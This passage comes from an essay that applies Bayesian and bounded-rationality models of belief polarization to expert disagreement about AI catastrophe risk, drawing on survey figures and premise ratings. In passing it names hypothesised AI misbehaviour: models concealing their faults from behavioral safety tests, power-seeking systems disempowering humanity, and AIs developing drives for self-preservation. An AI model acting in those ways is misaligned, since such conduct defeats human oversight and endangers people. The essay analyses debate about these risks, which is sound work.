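| Credence that the source is truthful, before | 70% | 70% |
| Credence that the source is truthful, after | 81% | 32% |

If H is true, the source reports it with probability 85%, which is the 70% chance that it is truthful plus half of the remaining 30%. If H is false, the probability is 15%. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 5.7 for both of them, so both become more confident of H and their beliefs about it move closer together. But Sam expected a truthful source to deny H, so he also suspects that this one is guessing, and the two now differ more in how much they trust it.

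Henderson and Gebharter prove in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that, in models like this one, a single report can never move two people's beliefs in opposite directions. That can happen only if the model also allows for a source that misleads. If Sam had thought the source 20% likely to be truthful, 30% likely to be guessing and 50% likely to say the opposite of the truth, its report would have lowered his credence in H from 10% to about 6%.

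With two sources, people can polarize without anyone suspecting deception. Suppose Nora is 90% confident in a claim, H, and Sam is 10% confident. Both give each of two research groups a 70% chance of being truthful, and otherwise expect it to guess. The first group reports H and the second denies it. The reports cancel out, so Nora stays at 90% and Sam at 10%. But Nora now gives the first group a 74% chance of being truthful and the second 8%, while Sam's figures are the reverse. The groups then disagree about an unrelated claim, G, which Nora and Sam both consider 50% likely. When the first group reports G and the second denies it, Nora's confidence in G rises to 83% and Sam's falls to 17%.

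This model is strictly Bayesian, and it suggests why people who disagree about one question might come to disagree about others. But it exaggerates the effect. Real sources are neither perfectly truthful nor completely random, so a single dispute should change people's trust in them much less.

Henderson and Gebharter's main result is that at the last step, when reports conflict, two people can move apart if they trust different sources, even if they began with the same credence in the disputed claim, but not if they trust the sources equally. In one of their examples, Alice starts at 75% and Bob at 25%. Alice gives one source a 60% chance of being reliable and the other 40%, and Bob does the reverse. After conflicting reports, Alice goes to 87% and Bob to 20%. If people's trust in the sources were unrelated to their opinions, they would move apart in this way at most a quarter of the time.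 The example of Nora and Sam shows how an earlier dispute can lead people to trust sources that share their opinions, which would make moving apart more common.

### Simulated conversations

*Why Bayesian Agents Polarize* (Olsson 2020) discusses simulations, run with a program called Laputa, in which people in a network try to find out whether a claim p is true. They can consult private sources or hear from each other, but every message is either "p" or "not p". Each person weighs a range of possibilities for how reliable each source is, from always right to always wrong, and revises those weights as messages arrive.

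In Olsson's simplest case, Mary is 75% confident that p is true and John is 25% confident. A source repeatedly tells them that p is true. Both think the source is probably no better than a coin toss, but might be somewhat better or worse. The first report changes neither person's confidence, but with each later report Mary's rises and John's falls, until they are nearly certain of opposite answers.

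Olsson presents this as Bayesian updating, but strict conditioning on all the reports would not change John's or Mary's confidence in p. Their views of the source are symmetrical, so they think it as likely to be right 60% of the time as 40% of the time. A source that is right 60% of the time when p is true will say "p" exactly as often as one that is right 40% of the time when p is false. John and Mary therefore can't tell from the reports which situation they are in, however often they hear "p".

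Laputa seems to reach a different answer because it stores belief and trust separately after each report. The first report makes Mary trust the source more because it agrees with her, and the second makes her more confident of p because she now trusts the source. But her extra trust was only warranted if p was true, so she uses her prior twice, much as Lord and colleagues accused their subjects of doing. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) notes that learning in Olsson's model depends on the order in which messages arrive, which wouldn't happen under strict conditioning on the same messages. It also describes simulations of isolated people in which those who revised their trust this way did about as well as, and sometimes worse than, those who kept it fixed.

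Some polarization in Laputa does not depend on this shortcut. If John expects the source to be right 46% of the time and Mary expects 54%, a single report properly moves them apart, though only to about 22% and 78%.

*Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents* (Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel, 2018) is the most extensive study of the program. According to Olsson, it simulated 285 kinds of group, varying people's initial beliefs and how much they trusted themselves and each other. Every kind polarized to some degree, and most polarized as far as possible. Groups still polarized when people's trust was fixed, and when people couldn't repeat a message without first consulting their own source.

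Pallavicini and colleagues conclude that the simulated people in Laputa are not fully rational. People who disagree with someone as careful as themselves should also doubt their own investigations, and the simulated people never do. Olsson replies that such doubt couldn't prevent polarization, because groups polarize even when nobody consults a private source. That seems right about doubting investigations, but people who doubted their present opinion, whatever its basis, might still polarize less, and nobody in this exchange tested that.

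Olsson also argues that polarization can benefit a group, because average credence in the truth may rise. For example, if p is true and John starts at 10% instead of 25%, the average rises from 42.5% to 50% as Mary becomes nearly certain of p and John becomes nearly certain that it is false. But the conversation makes them less accurate as measured by average squared error, which rises from 0.44 to 0.50 because John's error grows by more than Mary's shrinks.

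### A scientific community that discounts its critics

In these simulations people exchange only their conclusions. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) shows that a community can also split when its members share all their data honestly. Its example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. Some doctors think the infection persists after a short course of antibiotics, and most think it doesn't. Both sides want to help patients and can read the same studies, but each discounts the other's evidence.

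In the model, scientists choose between an established treatment that works half the time and a new one that is either slightly better or slightly worse. The new treatment is in fact better. Scientists who think it is probably better test it each round and share the results with everyone. The others use the established treatment and learn nothing new from it, so they depend on their colleagues' results.

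Suppose Ian reports a result E to Jill. If their credences differ by d, her credence that E really happened becomes

P(E happened) = 1 − min(1, m × d) × (1 − P(E)),

where P(E) is how probable she thought E beforehand, and m sets how quickly disagreement reduces trust. She then averages the credences she would have if E happened and if it didn't, weighted by this number. Philosophers call this Jeffrey conditionalization, and use it for uncertain evidence. The algebra simplifies here. Jill makes a fraction 1 − m × d of the change she would have made if she fully trusted Ian, and none at all once m × d reaches 1.

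For example, let m be 2, and suppose the new treatment works either 60% or 40% of the time. Ian is 60% confident that it is better and Jill is 30% confident. He tries it on ten patients and it works for seven, which raises his confidence to 88%. The same result would raise Jill's to 68% if she fully trusted him, but she moves only 40% of the way, to 45%. The gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43, so she will discount his next result more heavily.

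O'Connor and Weatherall ran 1,000 simulations for each combination of settings. They varied the size of the community from 2 to 20 scientists, the new treatment's success rate from 50.1% to 80%, the number of trials per round from 1 to 100, and m from 0 to 3. Overall, 50% of runs ended in stable polarization, 40% in agreement on the better treatment and 10% in agreement on the worse one. They warn that these shares depend on the settings, and count a run as polarized even if only one scientist holds out. Disagreement becomes permanent only if some scientists stop listening to others completely, which never happens when m is 1 or less. With m at 1, however, consensus takes two or three times as long as it does with no discounting.

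The discount rule is a heuristic, and O'Connor and Weatherall don't claim that it is individually rational. But they note that a strict Bayesian with suitable beliefs about what Ian would report could make the same changes. Even if Jill thinks Ian's reports are honest, a partial discount wastes some good evidence but still passes Dorst's accuracy test, because she expects to end up more accurate than if she had heard nothing.

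In a second version of the model, scientists treat reports from distant colleagues as evidence for the opposite conclusion. This makes polarization slightly more common and usually leaves more people with false beliefs. Treating reports this way fails Dorst's test unless Jill thinks Ian is likely to mislead her, and in the model nobody misleads anyone.

Distrust helps when someone is misleading others, as the tobacco industry did about smoking. O'Connor and Weatherall suggest distrusting sources whose results persistently differ from most other people's, rather than sources whose opinions differ from one's own. This would avoid some needless splits, but it could lead people to ignore a minority that is right.

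### Remembering only some of the reasons

*Rational social and political polarization* (Singer, Bramson and colleagues, 2018) presents a model without distrust. In it, 50 people share reasons for and against a claim. Everyone accepts every reason at its true weight, but each person can remember only seven of the 500 reasons. A person's opinion is the total weight of the reasons she remembers on one side minus the total on the other.

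The result depends on what people forget. When they forget a random reason or the weakest one, discussion brings the group to agreement. Singer and colleagues also tried a "coherence-minded" rule, under which people forget the weakest reason against whatever view all their reasons currently support. Under this rule, only 45 of 1,000 groups reached a common view. When people also received new reasons from outside the group, no group did. Most groups still polarized when everyone could remember half of 100 reasons, so the effect doesn't require very poor memories.

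This is a way of managing a limited memory and doesn't involve Bayesian updating. Singer and colleagues defend it with the case of Ada, who can remember only four reasons. She has reasons of weight 6 and 7 for a claim and 6 and 8 against it, so she leans against it by 1. A new reason of weight 5 for the claim makes her lean in favor by 4. If she then forgets the weakest reason, the new one, she returns to a view she has just seen to be wrong.

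The coherence-minded rule avoids this, but it has a similar fault. Ada would forget the opposing reason of weight 6 and then favor the claim by 10, although everything she had heard supported it by only 4. She would become more confident without learning anything. This step fails Dorst's test, because the information she loses bears on the question she is deciding. Ada could avoid both problems by remembering the total of 4, which takes much less memory than a list of reasons.

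### Who trusts whom on AI risk

These models can explain the split over AI risk only if people rely mainly on those who already agree with them. There is some evidence of separate research communities, though most of it concerns a different divide. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analyzed 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and on AI ethics, a field more concerned with present harms such as biased algorithms. They found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other, and that 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two.

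The study is only indirect evidence about whether skeptics of AI catastrophe risk and those concerned about it trust each other. Researchers who never write papers together may still read and believe each other's work, and ethics researchers are not the same group as those who put the risk near zero.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a parallel system for sharing knowledge, which safety researchers built partly because traditional publishing is too slow for people who expect human-level AI soon. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies the main channels as web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. Academics who don't follow the forums could miss many of the arguments, and those who distrust work without formal review could discount the ones they do see. But there seem to be no published figures on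 how often the two sides cite, review or fund each other.

The estimates fit O'Connor and Weatherall's model poorly. The superforecasters' median of 0.38% and the safety leaders' median of 25% differ by about 0.25 in probability, so people at those medians would stop learning from each other's results only if m were at least 4, which is beyond the range O'Connor and Weatherall tested. People might instead judge distance in log odds, which would put the two medians much further apart, but nobody has measured how either group discounts the other's evidence.

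### Why many estimates can count as few

People also rely directly on each other's conclusions. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, a forum post about forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, asks people to say whose view they are adopting and suggests doing the same for estimates of catastrophe risk. In October 2022, 91 forum users answered a survey advertised in the post about whose views on timelines they deferred to. They most often named their own judgement and Ajeya Cotra's, a researcher who works on such forecasts. The respondents were self-selected and the question wasn't about risk, but the answers suggest that some people in this community rely on the same few forecasts.

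Estimates that agree are much stronger evidence when they are independent. Suppose ten researchers each report evidence that is twice as probable if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. If they found it independently, the combined likelihood ratio is 2^10, or 1,024, which would raise someone's probability of catastrophe from 1% to 91%. If nine of them are repeating what the tenth told them, the ratio is still 2, and that probability should rise only to 2%.

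Partial deference has a large effect too. Suppose 59 people each average their own judgement with the same published forecast, and the judgements and the forecast all have independent errors of the same typical size. Averaging halves each person's expected squared error, so deferring is sensible for each of them. But every estimate now contains the forecast's error, so combining the estimates doesn't cancel it out. The average of all 59 is only about as accurate as the average of four independent judgements.

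Olsson describes an extreme case, a simulated "closed room" in which people trusted each other and nobody could consult an outside source. At the start, their average credence in a claim was just over 50%. After ten rounds of conversation, nearly everyone was certain of it, though they had received no new evidence from outside.

If each community defers to a few of its own members, the disagreement over AI risk could be between a handful of people whose views the others repeat. Such deference seems unlikely among the superforecasters, whose estimates still ranged over many orders of magnitude after they had debated each other. It is more plausible among the safety leaders, all of whom answered between 5% and 95%. But their narrower range could also come from similar background beliefs or from who chooses to enter the field, so it doesn't show how much they defer.

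## Choosing what to read and investigate

Nobody has time to read everything about AI risk, so people must choose which evidence to look at. Someone who wants only the truth can have a good reason to choose a source that favors her existing view. She will then usually become more confident in that view.

### Two biased sources

Suppose Helen is 80% confident that an AI system is safe. She must approve or block it, and she has time to consult one source. Source A is lenient. It reports every safe system as "safe", but it also reports half of risky systems as "safe". Source B is strict. It reports every risky system as "risky", but it also reports half of safe systems as "risky".

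| | Source A | Source B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a "safe" report | 90% | 40% |
| Helen's credence that the system is safe after a "safe" report | 89% | 100% |
| Her credence that it is safe after a "risky" report | 0% | 67% |
| Her chance of deciding correctly | 90% | 80% |

Without reading anything, Helen would approve the system and have an 80% chance of being right. Source B can't improve on that, because even after a "risky" report she would still think the system was probably safe. Source A changes her decision one time in ten, and the change is always correct. She should also choose A if she only wants accurate beliefs, because it reduces her expected squared error from 0.16 to 0.09, while B reduces it to 0.13.

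So Helen reads A, and nine times in ten she ends up 89% confident that the system is safe. Frank starts out 20% confident. By the same reasoning, he reads B, and he estimates a 90% chance that he will end up 11% confident.

Reflection still holds, since Helen's expected credence is 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 0% = 80%. She and Frank also won't necessarily polarize. If the system is safe, Helen is certain to hear "safe", while Frank has an even chance of hearing "risky". If he hears "risky", the gap between them grows from 60 points to 78; otherwise he learns that the system is safe, and the gap shrinks to 11. The odds are the same if the system is risky.

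If Helen and Frank then told each other what they had read, their extra disagreement would disappear. "Safe" from A has a likelihood ratio of 2 and "risky" from B has one of 1/2, so Helen would return to 80% and Frank to 20%. Selective reading can explain why people have different evidence, but not a disagreement that remains after they pool it.

Helen and Frank would also come to agree if they could read unlimited independent reports for free. Each "safe" report from A doubles Helen's odds that the system is safe, so ten in a row would make her 99.98% confident. A risky system has about one chance in a thousand of getting ten such reports. Frank would learn the truth from B in the same way. But suppose each report costs Helen a twentieth of what a correct decision is worth to her. If she reads only A, a second report is worth the cost and a third isn't, so she stops after two "safe" reports,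 94% confident that the system is safe. She would judge a quarter of risky systems to be safe.

### Models of biased advice

Calvert argued in 1985 that biased advice can be useful even if it is no cheaper than neutral advice and isn't valued for its own sake. Myers argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998) that it is useful because of its unexpected recommendations, which can warn a leader of dangers in a way that a neutral adviser can't. For example, people should take notice if a company's own engineers call its product dangerous.

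Suen (2004), in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*, emphasizes that the advice is coarse, in that an adviser passes on a recommendation without all the evidence behind it. If Helen could see B's evidence, she could tell a serious warning from a routine one. Suen also finds that the resulting bias can last forever if information takes money or effort to get. The argument also depends on how reliable the sources are. B reports half of all safe systems as "risky". If it did so for fewer than one in eight, it would be more useful to Helen than A.

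In these models people get little chance to plan a course of reading. Che and Mierendorff (2018), in *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention*, let a person read for as long as she is willing to pay, dividing her attention between two sources like A and B as she goes. Her best strategy depends on the cost of reading and on her starting credence:

- If reading is very costly, she should decide at once.
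- At moderate costs, she should read the like-minded source until she is sure enough to stop, unless she is already that sure.
- At low costs, people with fairly firm views should still read the like-minded source, but people with moderate views should read the opposing one.

Moderates gain from the opposing source because it keeps them uncertain, so they keep reading. If it doesn't confirm their view, they gradually lose confidence until they divide their attention equally between both sources, and they continue until one source provides proof. They take longer to decide than people with firmer views but never decide wrongly.

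In a simple version of the model with at most two readings, a correct decision earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and each reading loses 0.125. When a source is able to reveal the truth, it does so 85% of the time. People whose credence is between 27% and 73% should start with the opposing source. Those from 7% to 27%, or from 73% to 93%, should choose the like-minded one, and anyone more certain should decide without reading. As the penalty for reading shrinks or the penalty for mistakes grows, reading becomes worthwhile for more people, and in the limit for everyone who isn't already certain.

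*Inattention and belief polarization* (Nimark and Sundaresan, 2019) studies people who can choose what kind of signal to receive. It identifies a confirmation effect, in which people choose signals likely to support what they already believe, and a complacency effect, in which people with firmer beliefs choose less informative signals. People who are sure enough choose signals that carry no information. Together, the two effects can divide initially identical people into two clusters at opposite extremes.

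The complacency effect depends on how the model measures the effort of getting information. It always holds if effort depends on a signal's capacity, meaning the most information it could carry regardless of what the person already believes. It doesn't always hold if effort depends on the expected reduction in the person's own uncertainty, because someone who is nearly certain has little uncertainty left to reduce and so needs little effort. The prediction of two clusters also fits the surveys of AI researchers poorly.

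*The Status Quo and Belief Polarization of Inattentive Agents* (Novák, Matveenko and Ravaioli, 2024) shows that people can polarize even when they start with the same beliefs, because they have different decisions to make. Suppose Paul and Rita think a safety test is equally likely to catch 10%, 50% or 90% of dangerous models, so both expect 50%. Paul will adopt the test only if it catches more than 70%, so he checks only whether it does. Rita already uses the test and will drop it only if it catches less than 30%, so she checks only that. If the true figure is 50%, both start with the right estimate, but Paul rules out 90% and his estimate falls to 30%, while Rita rules out 10% and hers rises to 70%. Novák and colleagues report that a laboratory experiment confirmed this kind of systematic polarization.

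Limited attention doesn't always divide people into separate audiences. In *Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (2019), two news outlets compete by choosing how biased and how precise to be, and the reader does best by giving them equal attention at every moment. In *Rationally Inattentive Echo Chambers* (2021), people can learn from their peers as well as from original sources. If there are two types of people, equally common and otherwise alike, echo chambers are the only outcome when the society is large, attention is limited and people are hard to learn from.

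### Learning traps

A research community can also choose its evidence badly even when every member chooses sensibly. *Overabundant Information and Learning Traps* (2018) models researchers who take turns choosing a source, each picking whichever is most useful for one prediction, given what earlier researchers found. Some communities end up learning as fast as possible, but others fall into a "learning trap", where they keep using inferior sources and learn slowly.

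For example, suppose researchers want to measure how dangerous a kind of model is, and their uncertainty about it has a standard deviation of 1. They can choose between three kinds of study:

- a crude direct study, with a typical error of 2;
- a precise behavioral test, with a typical error of only 0.3, except that the models' concealment of their faults shifts every result by the same unknown amount, typically about 3;
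- a measurement of that shift, with a typical error of 0.3.

If each researcher wants her own study to reveal as much as possible about the danger, she will choose a crude study. Measuring the shift alone reveals nothing about the danger, and a behavioral test reveals little until the shift is known. Every later researcher faces the same choice, so after twenty crude studies their uncertainty is still 0.41. One behavioral test and one measurement of the shift would have reduced it to 0.39.

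A community avoids the trap if studies that people run for their own reasons also happen to reveal the shift. *All Substitution Is Local* (2026) explains that a community falls into such a trap when one more report from a source couldn't change what anyone does, so the community drops the source too early. Source B is in this position for Helen, because one "risky" report from it wouldn't lead her to block the system, but three in a row would.

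### Whether people choose sources this way

In *How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?*, Charness, Oprea and Yuksel (2018) tested 344 people in a laboratory. Participants had to guess the color of a ball drawn from an urn, and knew how many balls of each color the urn held. Before guessing, they chose one of two computerized advisers, knowing how often each adviser gave each report.

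In some rounds the advisers were like sources A and B, so the like-minded adviser was the better choice. In others, the advisers sometimes gave no report but never gave a false one, so the opposing adviser was better. For example, suppose an alarmist source reveals 70% of risky systems and 30% of safe ones, and a reassuring source does the reverse. Helen would decide correctly 94% of the time with the alarmist source and 86% of the time with the reassuring one. With either kind of bias, she should choose the source more likely to prove her wrong if she is wrong.

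Participants chose the better adviser 64% of the time when that adviser was like-minded, but only 52% of the time, little better than chance, when that adviser was the opposing one. They chose correctly 89% of the time when one adviser was plainly more informative than the other, so they weren't simply confused by the task. About 70% of them followed a recognizable rule with at most two exceptions. Among these, 35% chose optimally, 35% always chose the like-minded adviser, and 17% always chose the opposing one.

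Nobody has a stake in the color of a ball, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation. Many participants defended their rule as a sensible strategy. If a person reads only like-minded sources, we therefore can't tell from her reading habits alone whether she has worked out that those sources are the most useful or is following a rule of thumb that she would also follow where it was a mistake.

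### Research and careers in AI safety

The two-source example, applied directly to AI risk, implies that most people would read the same things. Typical superforecasters and safety leaders both think a catastrophe is unlikely, so if they all acted on whichever outcome they thought more likely, they would all choose a source like A. They would choose different sources from each other if the decision depended on whether the risk was above a threshold between their estimates, such as 5%. A forecaster whose estimate is 0.38% would then look for evidence that could raise it above 5%, and a safety researcher whose estimate is 25% would look for evidence that could lower it below 5%.

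Much safety research doesn't fit this prediction. Researchers often look for failures, such as by trying to make a model misbehave, and a search for failures resembles source A, which Frank should avoid. They probably do this because they want to fix the failures, which is worth doing whatever they think of the overall risk. This research also doesn't have to make them more worried. If Frank read A, he would get a "safe" report 60% of the time, and that report would raise his credence that the system is safe to 33%. But he would have to give full weight to the searches that found nothing, which are harder to publish and easier to forget.

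The complacency effect might explain why some skeptics read little about AI risk. For someone 99.9% confident that a system is safe, consulting A raises the chance of a correct decision by only 0.05 percentage points. Some researchers are unfamiliar with safety concepts, perhaps because they have reasonably spent their time on other things. However, Che and Mierendorff's result about high-stakes mistakes makes this a weak defense when a mistake could lead to existential catastrophe. A skeptic would do better to argue that the available reading is uninformative, or that nothing she decides will affect the outcome.

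Funders may fall into a learning trap in which questions that could settle the dispute get little money from anyone. A funder who is convinced of the risk may gain more by paying for safeguards than by paying for research into whether the risk is real, and a funder who thinks the risk is negligible has little reason to pay for either. This is conjecture, since there seem to be no published figures on how much each side spends on research that could change its mind. The two groups in the 2023 adversarial collaboration preferred different cruxes, but that doesn't show what either side funds.

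It is also unclear whether people enter safety work because they are worried or become worried after they join. Reflection implies that someone who trusts how she will update should not expect joining the field to raise her estimate on average. But the average within the field can rise if people leave when they are reassured. Suppose ten people like Frank, who are 80% confident that a system is risky, start working on its safety. If one finds proof that it is safe and leaves, the other nine will be 89% confident that it is risky. The average among all ten is still 80%, but a survey of the field would miss the person who left.

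Nobody appears to have published risk estimates from the same people before and after they entered safety work. The high estimates at the Harvard event on AI risk suggest that many people are worried before they enter the field, although some attendees may already have worked in it. Training programs could collect better evidence by asking all applicants for an estimate and asking again two years later. Rejected applicants would provide a comparison group.

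## Linked premises and the formation of AI risk worldviews

Arguments that AI will cause a catastrophe usually have several steps, and people who differ only moderately about each step can disagree widely about the conclusion. Whether they also form separate groups depends on whether those who find one step likely tend to find the others likely too.

### Multiplying six ratings

Suppose a catastrophe happens only if six premises are all true. Each person gives every premise a probability of either 0.8 or 0.4, assuming the earlier premises are true, and multiplies the six numbers to get the probability that all six are true. Someone who gives every premise 0.4 gets 0.4^6, or about 0.4%. Raising any one premise to 0.8 doubles the result, so someone who gives every premise 0.8 gets about 26%.

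The table shows two invented populations. In the first, half the people rate each premise high, and knowing a person's rating of one premise doesn't help predict her rating of another. In the second, half the people have a worried worldview and half have a relaxed one, and each rating matches the person's worldview 90% of the time.

| High ratings | Estimate of catastrophe | Share of people, unrelated ratings | Share of people, two worldviews |
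| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.4% | 2% | 27% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 9% | 18% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 23% | 5% |
| 3 | 3.3% | 31% | 1% |
| 4 | 6.6% | 23% | 5% |
| 5 | 13% | 9% | 18% |
| 6 | 26% | 2% | 27% |

The first population has one peak, near 3%, and only about 3% of people are at the two ends. The second has a peak at each end, with more than half the people at the ends and hardly anyone in the middle. Each row doubles the estimate, so these are peaks on a log scale. The second population's peaks are close to the medians of the superforecasters and the safety leaders, but other ratings would have put them elsewhere.

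Nobody in either population holds an extreme view about any single premise. Half the people in each population rate any given premise high, so a pollster who asked about one premise at a time couldn't tell the populations apart. But the average estimated probability of catastrophe is 4.7% in the first population and 10% in the second, because people with six high ratings raise the average by more than people with six low ratings reduce it.

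### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises in a 2021 report. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report, he estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, and raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later had superforecasters rate the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) compares their combined ratings with his original ones.

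The table also includes two of the report's earlier reviewers: Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. "The systems" are highly capable AIs that can plan and understand their situation well enough to seek power. Each rating assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Garfinkel | Kokotajlo |
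| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timelines: it is feasible to build the systems by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 30% | 77% |
| Incentives: there are strong reasons to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty: safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 58% | 15% | 75% |
| High-impact failures: some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 50% | 90% |
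| Disempowerment: this grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 30% | 95% |
| Catastrophe: that loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 75% | 98% |
| Product of the six ratings | 5% | 0.2% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Overall estimate given | 5% | 1% | 0.4% | 65% |

Garfinkel's and Kokotajlo's ratings never differ by more than a factor of five, but Garfinkel's are always lower, so the products of their ratings differ by a factor of more than 100. Their disagreement looks like the one between the two invented worldviews.

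The reviewers as a group fit that pattern only partly. Among the ten of twelve who rated all of the first five premises, those who thought alignment was difficult also tended to think disempowerment likely (a correlation of about 0.8). But those who thought the systems more likely by 2070 tended to see weaker incentives to build them (about −0.4). The average correlation across all pairs of these premises is about 0.27, though with only ten people, the true figure could easily be much higher or lower.

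The superforecasters rated the first three premises as more likely than Carlsmith did and the last three as less likely, so their disagreement isn't just a difference in overall worry. Their probabilities for the first three multiply to 42%, compared with his 21%, and for the last three to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They seem to have expected that powerful AI would arrive and be hard to align, but that people would contain its failures. Part of the difference may also be ethical, since Carlsmith regards the last premise as substantially philosophical.

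Kokotajlo and the superforecasters gave overall estimates well above the products of their ratings of the individual premises. They may have been correcting for what Carlsmith calls the "multiple stage fallacy". People rating a long series of premises may forget to assume that the earlier ones are true, or may avoid extreme ratings, and so arrive at a product that is too low.

When premises are linked, people who forget the earlier ones while rating the later ones can underestimate the risk. Suppose Maya thinks two worldviews are equally likely: the worried one, on which each premise is 80% likely, and the relaxed one, on which each is 40% likely. She rates the first premise at 60%, and if she uses 60% for all six, multiplying them gives 4.7%. But each premise, if true, is evidence for the worried worldview, so her rating should rise from one premise to the next, reaching 79% for the sixth.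 Multiplying these ratings gives 13%. So someone torn between the two worldviews should be much closer in log odds to the worried group's estimate than to the relaxed group's.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field surveyed AI experts in general to look for linked beliefs. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses (about 10%). Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale and reported how well they knew eight technical concepts. Field didn't ask them to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

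Field describes two clusters of beliefs. People with the "AI as controllable tool" view think that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that people overstate the catastrophic risks. They also tend to want human-level AI sooner. People with the "AI as uncontrollable agent" view think that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

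To draw these clusters, Field linked two answers if their correlation was at least 0.25 and statistically significant. This threshold is low, since at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Field also selected the statements with the strongest correlations for the diagram. Many respondents agreed with statements from opposite clusters. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

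Many respondents didn't know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. For "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The figure for "scalable oversight", meaning ways of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors, was 58%. (Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

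People who knew these concepts were more worried. Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% thought we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, which is below the threshold Field used for linking beliefs. Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who already find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it, which would produce the same correlation.

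The small group of safety researchers, who tend to be both familiar with the concepts and worried, could also explain part of this pattern. Most came from the fellowship program that funded Field's work. Field's percentages for respondents' careers fit a total of 86 people better than 111. With 86 respondents, only eight would be safety researchers, and the group's average answers may come from just seven people.

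Field also randomly assigned respondents to read one of three warnings about advanced technology or an ordinary news story about AI. Opinions barely changed after any of the four passages, which Field takes as a sign of robust worldviews. But only 87 people finished that part, about 22 per passage, so the experiment would probably have missed a modest effect.

### Why correlation doesn't prove two populations

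Correlated beliefs about AI could come from two groups or from a continuous range of opinion. Height and shoe size, for example, are correlated even though people don't divide into a large group and a small one.

Two hypothetical populations rating the six premises can illustrate both possibilities. In the first, people again have either a worried or a relaxed worldview, but each rating now matches it only 75% of the time. The second has no groups. Each person has a leaning, which is her chance of rating any given premise high. Leanings range from 0% to 100%, and 50% is the most common. If leanings near 0% and 100% are suitably rare, the correlation between ratings of any two premises is 0.25 in both populations.

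| High ratings | Share of people, two worldviews | Share of people, continuous leanings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 15% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 13% | 17% |
| 4 | 16% | 16% |
| 5 | 18% | 15% |
| 6 | 9% | 10% |

The population with two worldviews has two peaks and the other has one, but correlations between pairs of premises could not distinguish them. An analyst would have to count how many people gave each *combination* of answers. The shares in the table differ by at most four percentage points, so telling the populations apart this way would take many more than 111 respondents. Field's results, which show that some beliefs about AI go together, are compatible with either population.

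### What podcast guests disagree about

Some disagreements may exist only because of other disagreements. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to separate these from the rest, using interviews from 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to extract each guest's arguments about AI and classify the premises as claims about current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or value judgements. The models then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments, even if the speakers had never met.

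A *root* disagreement doesn't depend on any other, and a *derivative* disagreement would disappear if its root were resolved. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy disagree on seven points about existential risk. Four derive from one root, which is whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two roots are whether good AIs could stop rogue ones before the damage is permanent, and whether the historical pattern of people finding countermeasures applies to such risks.

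For existential risk, the models found 19,499 disagreements across nearly 7,500 pairs of arguments. About a third of the disagreements were derivative. The table compares the root disagreements with the premises that speakers used, averaged over pairs.

| Type of claim | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
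| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Speakers often discussed current facts but relatively rarely disagreed about them. They disagreed mainly about what will happen and what would cause it. Speakers often leave value judgements unstated, which makes them easy to miss, but the models were also meant to recover unstated premises.

The arguments also resemble Field's clusters. Koçak and colleagues sum up the dispute as "design" versus "emergence", in which optimists see AI as something its makers can control and pessimists expect it to develop in ways its makers can't control.

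Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation. But the study relied on the models themselves to identify which disagreements were roots, based on whether resolving one would also resolve another. The study also covers only what guests said in public, which may differ from the reasons they hold their views. For example, someone might come to fear AI for one reason and learn the rest of the argument later.

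### "AI as Normal Technology" and "AI 2027"

Two widely read descriptions of AI's future appeared in April 2025. In one, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they also count as "normal" despite their transformative effects. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes their prediction that AI's largest economic and social effects will take decades.

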